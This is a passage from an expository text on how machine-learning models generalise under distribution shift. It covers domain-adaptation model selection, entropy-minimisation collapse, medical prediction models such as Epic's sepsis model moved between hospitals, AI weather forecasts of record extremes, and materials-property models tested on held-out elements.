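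Musgrave and colleagues tested three label-free validators across 1.36 million measurements. None correlated well with target accuracy, and one seemed to correlate negatively. The accuracy lost through poor model selection was much larger than the differences between algorithms. A follow-up, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), compared eight validators on a million saved models and noted that most papers still selected models using target labels. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) extended such tests beyond images to text, tables and biomedical signals, with 51 shifts in all, and also found a clear gap between label-free selection and selection with target labels.

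Newer validators have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained ten adaptation algorithms on brain scans and chest X-rays, with several settings each, and saved 150 versions of every algorithm. Over seven transfers between datasets, the best version averaged 90.8%. The best single validator chose versions that averaged 81.5%, barely above the 80.7% from choosing by accuracy on source data.

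Their own method uses 13 validators to each pick a version of every algorithm, averages the predictions of the picked versions, and chooses the version that agrees most with this average. It reached 84.5%. The remaining gap of 6.4 points is somewhat exaggerated, because they picked the best of more than a thousand versions using the same images they measured it on, so part of that version's lead is luck. The method also fails when most of the picked versions make the same mistake, because it will then select a model that shares it.

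If several labelled source domains are available, an engineer can instead rehearse the shift by holding one of them out. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether this improves the choice of settings for ordinary supervised training. The procedure had two stages, with 64 combinations of settings for every target. On two image collections, Zaveri looked at the target results and designed a selection rule. It keeps the 16 combinations with the highest accuracy on held-out source images. From these it takes the one with the largest value of

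$$\bar A-\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{e=1}^k(A_e-\bar A)^2},$$

where $A_e$ is the accuracy on source domain $e$ after training on the other source domains, and $\bar A$ is the average over all $k$ of them. The rule thus prefers settings that do well on every held-out domain over settings that do very well on some.

Zaveri then applied the rule unchanged to two new collections, with 14 target domains between them. Compared with the usual choice by held-out source images, the rule changed target accuracy by an average of +0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. Changes for single targets ranged from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7. All 14 choices scored better on the source domains, which the rule is designed to achieve, but only five were more accurate on the target. Robustness to shifts among the source domains did not reliably predict robustness to the shift to a new domain.

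In the same study, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 combinations of settings for plain training on the first two collections. The combination chosen using held-out source images was on average only 0.9 points below the best one. For plain training, with no change in the rule, a source test can evidently rank settings quite well. It is less reliable for adaptation methods, whose extra settings control what happens on unlabelled target data.

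A few target labels are more useful for choosing a model than any of these scores. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) first use the agreement among candidate models to estimate which is best. They then repeatedly ask a person to label the example that would most help identify the best model, and update their estimates after each label. On 26 selection tasks, this method found a model within one point of the best more than half of the time with fewer than 25 labels, and more than 80% of the time with fewer than 100.

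### Adapting during use

A model can also keep learning from unlabelled inputs after deployment. A car's sign reader, which takes thousands of photographs a day, could adjust its weights as the weather changes. This is a form of test-time adaptation. It needs no source data, and a common version changes the weights to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions on each new batch of inputs.

With two classes, let $z$ be the model's score for an input and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability that it gives to class 1. The entropy then changes with the score at the rate

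$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p).$$

Gradient descent on the entropy therefore pushes a positive score up and a negative one down. The formula does not include the true label, so a step strengthens right and wrong predictions alike. The hope is that most predictions are right, and that making the model more certain about clear cases will also move similar doubtful ones to the correct side.

Adapting a model by minimising its entropy can make it less accurate. Suppose that a model classifies ten images correctly, seven with a score of 1 and three with a score of −1, and that adaptation may change only an offset $b$, which is added to every score. The average entropy is $0.7\,H(1+b)+0.3\,H(-1+b)$, where $H(z)$ is the entropy at score $z$, and it falls steadily as $b$ rises from zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising $b$. Once $b$ passes 1, every score is positive and the model puts all ten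 images in class 1. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 70%, even though it has become more confident. Researchers call this a collapse. It can happen because a model that gives every input the same label with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, even if many of those labels are wrong.

Real networks have many more weights to adjust, but the adaptation objective still rewards the same kind of change. Similar inputs also tend to arrive together in use. A car's camera may record few signs other than speed limits during an hour on a motorway, which pulls the weights towards that class just as the seven images pull the offset. An engineer can reset the weights at intervals, or add the spread term from the information maximisation score. That term penalises a collapse into predicting one class, but it also penalises correct predictions during that hour, because nearly all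 the signs are speed limits.

Entropy minimisation is safer when training still includes labelled source data, since a collapsed model would misclassify them. When Musgrave and colleagues tested this version, it raised average accuracy on Office31 from 81.3% to 85.8%, close to the result for domain-adversarial training. However, they used target labels to choose the settings and could discard any run that collapsed.

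### Where adaptation works

The successes have a good deal in common. In the tumour test, the kind of tissue and the meaning of the labels stay the same, but the new hospital's slides have different colours. These slides lie outside the old region of inputs but close to it, and the engineer has plenty of them. Someone who knows about staining can imitate part of the difference by augmentation, and the model learns more of it from pretraining on the new slides.

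Results are similar when moving from computer renderings to photographs. *DAM* (2025) reports that a network trained only on renderings correctly classified 46.9% of the photographs in the standard VisDA-C collection, and that SHOT, which adapts the trained network using unlabelled photographs, raised this to 82.4%. CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, reached 87.2% with no adaptation. Adaptation can still improve on CLIP. *COSMO* (2026), which uses CLIP as a guide, reports 91.4% on VisDA-C and 86.4% on Office-Home, a collection of household and office objects, where CLIP alone scored 72.2%. These benchmarks are familiar, and Musgrave and colleagues' audit is a reason to expect less in a new application.

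In these tests, unlabelled data helped little when the test data were only a new mix of familiar cases. Two of the WILDS datasets measure accuracy on groups that already occur in training, such as comments that mention a particular minority. On these comments, the best method reached 66.9% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for plain training. Even true labels for all the extra comments would have raised accuracy only to 69.4%, so adaptation had little room to improve it.

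Apart from the coloured digits, these benchmarks almost never change the rule linking inputs to labels, and self-training cannot detect such a change. If a sign looks familiar but has a different meaning abroad, the model confidently predicts the meaning it learned at home. That prediction passes the threshold $\tau$ and becomes a pseudo-label. Its entropy is already low, so entropy minimisation either leaves the mistake in place or makes the model more confident in it.

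## What happens when a medical model moves to another hospital?

In most benchmarks for adaptation methods, a label means the same thing in every domain. Hospitals, however, sometimes differ in what they count as a case of a disease, as well as in the patients they treat and the machines they use. They also record what later happened to each patient, so researchers can check a model's predictions in a hospital whose data was not used to train it. This is called external validation, whereas internal validation uses new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data.

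Adding more hospitals to the data does not by itself make a test external. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) points out that if researchers pool images from all sites and split them at random into training and test sets, they measure performance on a known mixture of sites, not at an unseen one.

### Ranking and calibration

Most medical models return a risk score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of such a score $s$ is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of sick patients that the model flags against the share of healthy patients that it flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient $X^+$ scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one $X^-$, with ties counting as half:

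$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\big(s(X^+)>s(X^-)\big)+\tfrac12\Pr\big(s(X^+)=s(X^-)\big).$$

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that halved all its probabilities would keep the same AUC, although a patient with a 40% risk would now get a score of 20%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model is calibrated, then 20% of the patients to whom it gives a risk of 20% turn out to have the condition. To measure calibration, researchers often sort $n$ patients into groups with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error,

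$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of patients in group $b$, $\bar p_b$ their average predicted risk and $\bar y_b$ the share who have the condition.

A move can ruin calibration and leave ranking intact. Suppose a model is calibrated for a hospital where one chest X-ray in three shows pneumonia, and then moves to a hospital where one in a hundred does. If pneumonia looks the same in both, this is pure label shift. The AUC stays the same, because it does not depend on how many patients are sick. The correct odds of pneumonia, however, are now

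$$\frac{Q(1\mid x)}{Q(0\mid x)}=\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}\times\frac{Q(1)/Q(0)}{P(1)/P(0)},$$

which is about a fiftieth of the old odds. A patient with a score of 50% really has a risk of about 2%.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They trained the same type of convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept all the Indiana images for testing.

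| AUC by training data | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The two networks, each trained on images from one hospital system, did significantly worse on images from the other. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate loss.

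The network trained on both systems had the largest apparent drop in AUC, from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana, but much of that drop came from an inflated pooled score. Within the two home systems it scored only 0.733 and 0.805, about the same as the networks trained on each system alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank most pairs of patients correctly in the pooled test. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital system had an AUC of 0.861.

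A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell emergency patients from inpatients every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

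Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem by building training sets of 10,000 patients from each system. When 5% of the patients from each system had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The amount of data and the overall rate of pneumonia were the same both times, so the higher pooled score came from the network using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

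Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that extracted them from Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only raised the possibility. Although pneumonia was already familiar at every hospital, these differences produced both label shift and conditional shift.

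Removing the obvious cues does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia still relied on differences between data sources after the researchers cropped the images to the lungs.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a company whose patient-record software runs in many American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the training data came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

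In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations there, which found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

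The change of hospital explains only part of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one used by US public health authorities and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The rule was new in that respect, because the meaning of the label had changed.

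In a later test on about 77,000 adults at the same hospital, the model did much worse when only its early predictions were counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was relying on signs of the doctors' own suspicions, since tests and antibiotics appear in the record once a doctor suspects sepsis. The early hours of a stay are familiar from the training data, but sepsis is harder to predict then, when a warning would be useful.

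A new hospital may also see familiar kinds of cases in a different mix, with more patients who are hard to assess. In a study of nine hospitals in one network, the Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

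A model can seem to improve or deteriorate within the same hospital if the definition of the outcome changes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated a locally trained model on 198,494 patient encounters using three common definitions of sepsis, and found that its performance varied substantially between them.

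### Pregnancy, surgery and scanners

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of a model that combines several standard methods to identify high-risk pregnancies from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. The researchers trained it on public, mostly Asian datasets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.865, so the model still ranked patients well by risk. But its calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.234, which means that predicted risks differed from observed rates by about 23 percentage points on average.

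The model performed worse than its average among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUC in this group was 0.581, and it flagged two-thirds of those who were not at high risk. Ranking patients is harder when they are similar, but so many false alarms suggest that glucose had a different relation to the risk label in Nigeria. That would be conditional shift, although the sample is too small to establish it. Performance also depended on the training data. Models trained on one public source kept an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another fell to 0.816.

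The researchers also removed 1,987 duplicate records. Duplicates can inflate a model's internal score because the same record may appear in both the training and test sets. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* found 562 repeated readings in a dataset of 1,014 records.

Models that predict low body temperature during surgery also tend to score lower in external tests. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a systematic review of 28 studies and 60,796 patients found an average AUC of 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. The two averages may cover different models, since not every model is tested externally. Many models also used information from the operation itself, such as its total duration, which nobody knows when the patient enters the operating room. As with sepsis, part of the weakness comes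 from using data that are not available when the prediction is needed, and this would be a problem at the original hospital too. Hardly any of the studies formally assessed calibration.

When a model moves to a new scanner, the main change is in the equipment. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of plain training with six domain generalisation methods for grading how aggressive a prostate cancer is from magnetic resonance images (MRI). The researchers held out each domain in turn, and the average AUC on the held-out domains was 0.613 for plain training and 0.678 for the best method. That gain is statistically significant and larger than most on DomainBed, but the result is still too weak for a diagnosis. Like tumour slides from a new hospital, images from an unfamiliar scanner fall in a new region of inputs close to the old one.

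Outlining the prostate transfers better between hospitals than identifying aggressive tumours. *A comprehensive framework for multi-class prostate cancer classification using biparametric MRI* (2026) scores outlines by their overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The network scored 0.971 on data from its original source and 0.934 at two other institutions. The lowest average for any group of patients there was 0.911, for those with the most dangerous cancers. A prostate's outline is largely visible in the image and is defined the same way in every hospital. The signs of an aggressive tumour are subtler, so a change of scanner can more easily obscure them.

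### Are the failures typical?

A list of failures proves little if researchers mainly publish failures. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* by collecting every peer-reviewed external test they could find of one company's models. Their search covered 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 studies with over 2.3 million patients.

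| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in external tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration index predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. It performed well on average at other hospitals, over 542,983 encounters, although its AUC at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. This model and the one for deaths in intensive care may have worked well at new hospitals partly because hospitals agree on who has died, whereas they can disagree about who has sepsis.

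Part of the drop for the end-of-life model comes from which patients were tested. Two of the three studies included only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third included people aged 65 or older in general and found an AUC of 0.82. Telling a healthy pensioner from a dying one is easier than ranking two people with advanced cancer by risk of death.

Some sepsis models have transferred too. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes Sepsis Watch, a system that Duke University Hospital built and researchers then tested on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. It performed strongly across sites, though *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) calls such results uncommon. Even for Epic's first model, the external AUCs listed in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a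 Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) range from 0.47 to 0.83.

Reviews of other tasks often find moderate drops in performance. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, across 39 studies of models that distinguish two kinds of brain tumour, the share of metastases correctly identified fell from 88.9% in internal tests to 83.8% in external ones. But many models are never tested externally. *The Predictive Value of Machine Learning for Postoperative Delirium in Cardiac Surgery* (2026) includes validation results for 20 models, but only one of those results is external.

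### What local retraining achieved

A hospital with its own labelled records can correct a model in more than one way. The cheapest is recalibration, which keeps the model and refits only the conversion from scores to probabilities, for example

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the old probability, $p'$ is the new one, and the hospital's records determine $a$ and $b$. With $b=1$, this is exactly the correction for label shift. If $b$ is positive, the order of the patients does not change, so neither does the AUC. Recalibration could therefore have repaired much of the error in the Nigerian risk estimates, but not the poor ranking of women with high glucose. That requires retraining the model itself.

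Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, can be fine-tuned on records of a hospital's own past patients. It uses a large set of decision trees, whereas the first used a weighted sum of risk factors. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

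| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

On the same patients, the first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site. The second version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Its predictions therefore did not rely only on what doctors already suspected.

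Differences between hospitals remained after fine-tuning. The model did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, which fits earlier evidence that sepsis acquired in hospital is harder to predict. With Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The test also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

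The study may slightly exaggerate the improvement. The second model triggered alerts while the first ran silently, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on doctors' orders, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from local data, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its inputs and labels, and Wong and colleagues had no site that used the new model without fine-tuning.

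## Can models fitted to past observations predict unprecedented physical conditions?

The natural sciences allow cleaner tests of generalisation than medicine, where several things may have changed at once when a model fails at a new hospital. Physical laws still hold in extreme conditions, so researchers can remove extreme cases from the training data and then test the model on them, knowing that the inputs are new but the underlying rule is the same. They can often also compare the fitted model with a physical model, which calculates the answer from known equations.

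### Forecasting storms stronger than any in the training data

A conventional weather forecast solves the equations of atmospheric motion. Most AI weather models instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. They learn a function $M$ that turns the state of the atmosphere at one time into the state some hours later,

$$x(t+6\text{ hours})=M(x(t)),$$

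and reach further ahead by applying $M$ repeatedly to its own output.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they removed from the 1979 to 2015 data every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed the same number of snapshots at random but kept all the strong storms. Two further training sets each lacked strong storms in only one region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, then tested all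 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

The networks trained on the full data or the randomly thinned data forecast the growth of these storms fairly well, although they underestimated the peaks. The networks trained without strong storms forecast the growth poorly. When a forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, they followed its growth for about a day, but the predicted growth then slowed sharply near the edge of their training data, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began a day after the storm had crossed that edge, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours in 2023, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm.

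The usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because all three kinds of network were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest cyclones.

The thinned data still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa from winter storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, whereas storms at higher latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, so the same pressure goes with different winds. The networks did benefit from strong tropical cyclones in another ocean. When the training data lacked strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific, or only from the North Atlantic, the networks still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms in that ocean. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained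 without strong storms from that ocean did about as well as those trained on everything.

One might suspect that the failed forecasts broke a physical law that the good ones obeyed. Well above the surface, the pressure and wind of a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV,$$

where $V$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ the distance from it, $Z$ the height of a surface of equal pressure, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the training data included strong storms. The networks trained on everything therefore forecast strong storms without having learned the balance.

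Sun and colleagues studied only one kind of weather and one model, FourCastNet, which is no longer among the best. They expect the result to hold for newer models because those learn in much the same way, but they did not test this.

### Rain in Dubai

Forecasts of a storm in April 2024 seemed to contradict them. Around Dubai, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, almost twice the 33 mm maximum for that area in the training data of three newer models. Two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also forecast the event well.

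*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the AI forecasts to the same kind of transfer as between oceans. The training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere that brought as much rain or more. To test this, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data in which storms of this type outside Dubai never brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours. The new version still predicted the winds and pressures over Dubai correctly, but its rainfall forecast dropped to slightly above 30 mm.

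This shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the altered data contain false rainfall figures. A model trained on them learns that even the wettest storms of this type bring only 30 mm, whereas the cyclone experiment left the relevant storms out of the training data.

Having a similar event in the training data was not always enough either. GraphCast's training data included a storm of this type with 126 mm of rain in 12 hours, yet for five later storms with more than 90 mm, it predicted only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this underprediction to smoothing, since networks learn broad patterns more readily than small, sharp ones.

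### Record heat, cold and wind

A larger comparison by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, at first seemed to confirm that AI models cannot extrapolate. They collected every case in 2020 in which a place broke its record for that calendar month, including 162,751 heat records. Most of the AI models they tested were more accurate on ordinary weather than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, but HRES was more accurate on records at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and the models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data.

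Two studies from October 2026 dispute that reading. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' test each give a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error makes that forecast an average over the possible outcomes. Even a perfect average falls short on days that turn out to be extreme. Let $Y$ be the departure of the temperature from normal, and suppose $Y=m+\varepsilon$, where $m$ is a perfect forecast of the average and $\varepsilon$ is the part that nobody can predict. If both are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the average shortfall on days when $Y=y$ is

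$$\mathbb E[\,Y-m\mid Y=y\,]=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\;y,$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of the two parts. If a fifth of the variance is unpredictable, the perfect forecast is 2 degrees too low on a day 10 degrees above normal, and 3 degrees too low on a day 15 degrees above. The error grows linearly without any cap. HRES is a single simulated course of the weather and not an average, so it does not shrink towards normal in this way.

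A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which produce many possible forecasts and so give a probability for each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google, the figure was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, but the AI ensembles' probabilities for records still scored better.

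In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) defined the records using data up to 2021, so that they covered the training years of all four AI ensembles in the test. In forecasts two days ahead, these ensembles had 18% to 34% lower error than the physical one on a score that counts both missed heat records and false alarms. For thresholds far beyond the old record, their error was 55% to 62% lower. However, temperatures passed those thresholds in only 28 cases, and the physical ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often, so much of the AI advantage came from fewer false alarms. For wind, one AI ensemble was worse than the physical one throughout, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times.

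The comparison also depends on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single forecasts for 2020, the AI models predicted temperature records better than HRES when judged against ERA5, but worse when judged against ECMWF's own analysis. HRES had smaller errors for wind records with either reference, so Zhang and colleagues' finding is more secure for wind than for heat.

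None of this overturns the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks London's record may be normal for a summer day in Baghdad, and Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the data used to train a model globally may include similar conditions from elsewhere. Neither reply removed such conditions from the training data.

Cyclones remain hard to forecast even when the training data include strong ones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physical ensemble. But it underestimated their peak winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% on average. Better data on storm strength seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a global AI model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as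 on atmospheric data. Its intensity forecasts were better than those of HAFS, a specialised physical model with a far finer grid.

### Materials that only look new

Chemists and materials scientists often want to know whether a compound that nobody has made would be stable. Its formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements, is an important clue. Quantum-mechanical calculations can provide this value, but they are slow, so researchers train models on large databases of past calculations.

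Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, set up more than 700 tests in three such databases. Each test removed one group of materials from training, such as everything that contains a given element or has a given crystal symmetry, and then tested the model on that group. They measured success by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

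where $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Most tests were easy. The researchers removed one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials. In these tests, ALIGNN, a network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. A much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. The main failures were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

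To find out why, Li and colleagues checked for hidden overlap between training and test data. They took the features that a model computes for each material and compressed them to two dimensions, so that each material became a point $z$ on a map. They then estimated how densely the $n$ training points $z_i$ fill the area around each test point:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(z-z_i).$$

Here $K$ is a small bell-shaped bump, so $\hat p(z)$ is high where many training points lie nearby. A test material counts as covered if the density exceeds a fixed threshold.

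When magnesium compounds were left out of training, the remaining data still covered 76% of them. When oxygen compounds were left out, 87% of them lay outside the covered region, and $R^2$ was close to 0 for these but above 0.9 for the rest. Compounds of an element absent from training can therefore still fall within the covered region if the model describes atoms by properties that elements share, such as position in the periodic table. A language model that received each element only as text was accurate on ordinary held-out materials but did worst on most of the tests with missing elements.

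Overlap between training and test data affects how some claims about scale should be read. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* reports that its GNoME models became able to generalise out of distribution as their training data grew. One example, according to Li and colleagues, was predicting crystals with five or more elements after training only on simpler ones. In their own version of that test, the training data covered 92% of the complex crystals. GNoME also improved with scale on crystals from random searches, but this result does not show whether the training data covered those too.

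In the hard cases, more training data helped little or increased the error. As the number of fluorine-free training materials rose from 100 to 100,000, the error fell on other fluorine-free materials but rose on fluorine compounds. In the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials made the error on hydrogen compounds five times larger. The errors had centred on zero with the smaller training set, but the model trained on the larger one overestimated most energies. Li and colleagues suspect that the model fits the chemistry of the other elements more and more closely, and that the chemistry of hydrogen is too different, but they have not identified the root cause.

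The density check needs no labels, so an engineer can run it before relying on a prediction. It is only a rough guide, since some materials in dense areas had large errors and some in sparse areas had small ones. The check also depends on the model's features, and compressing them to two dimensions can distort distances.

A model with large errors may still rank materials usefully. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were too high but had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so a simple linear correction would remove much of the error. Training on some examples of the missing element can reduce the error more directly. In *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous*, a pretrained model of molybdenum alloys had an average energy error of 77 meV per atom when its fine-tuning data contained no examples of the added element, and 20 meV per atom when the data contained some.

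### From orbits to gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On solar systems not in the training data, its predictions reached an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

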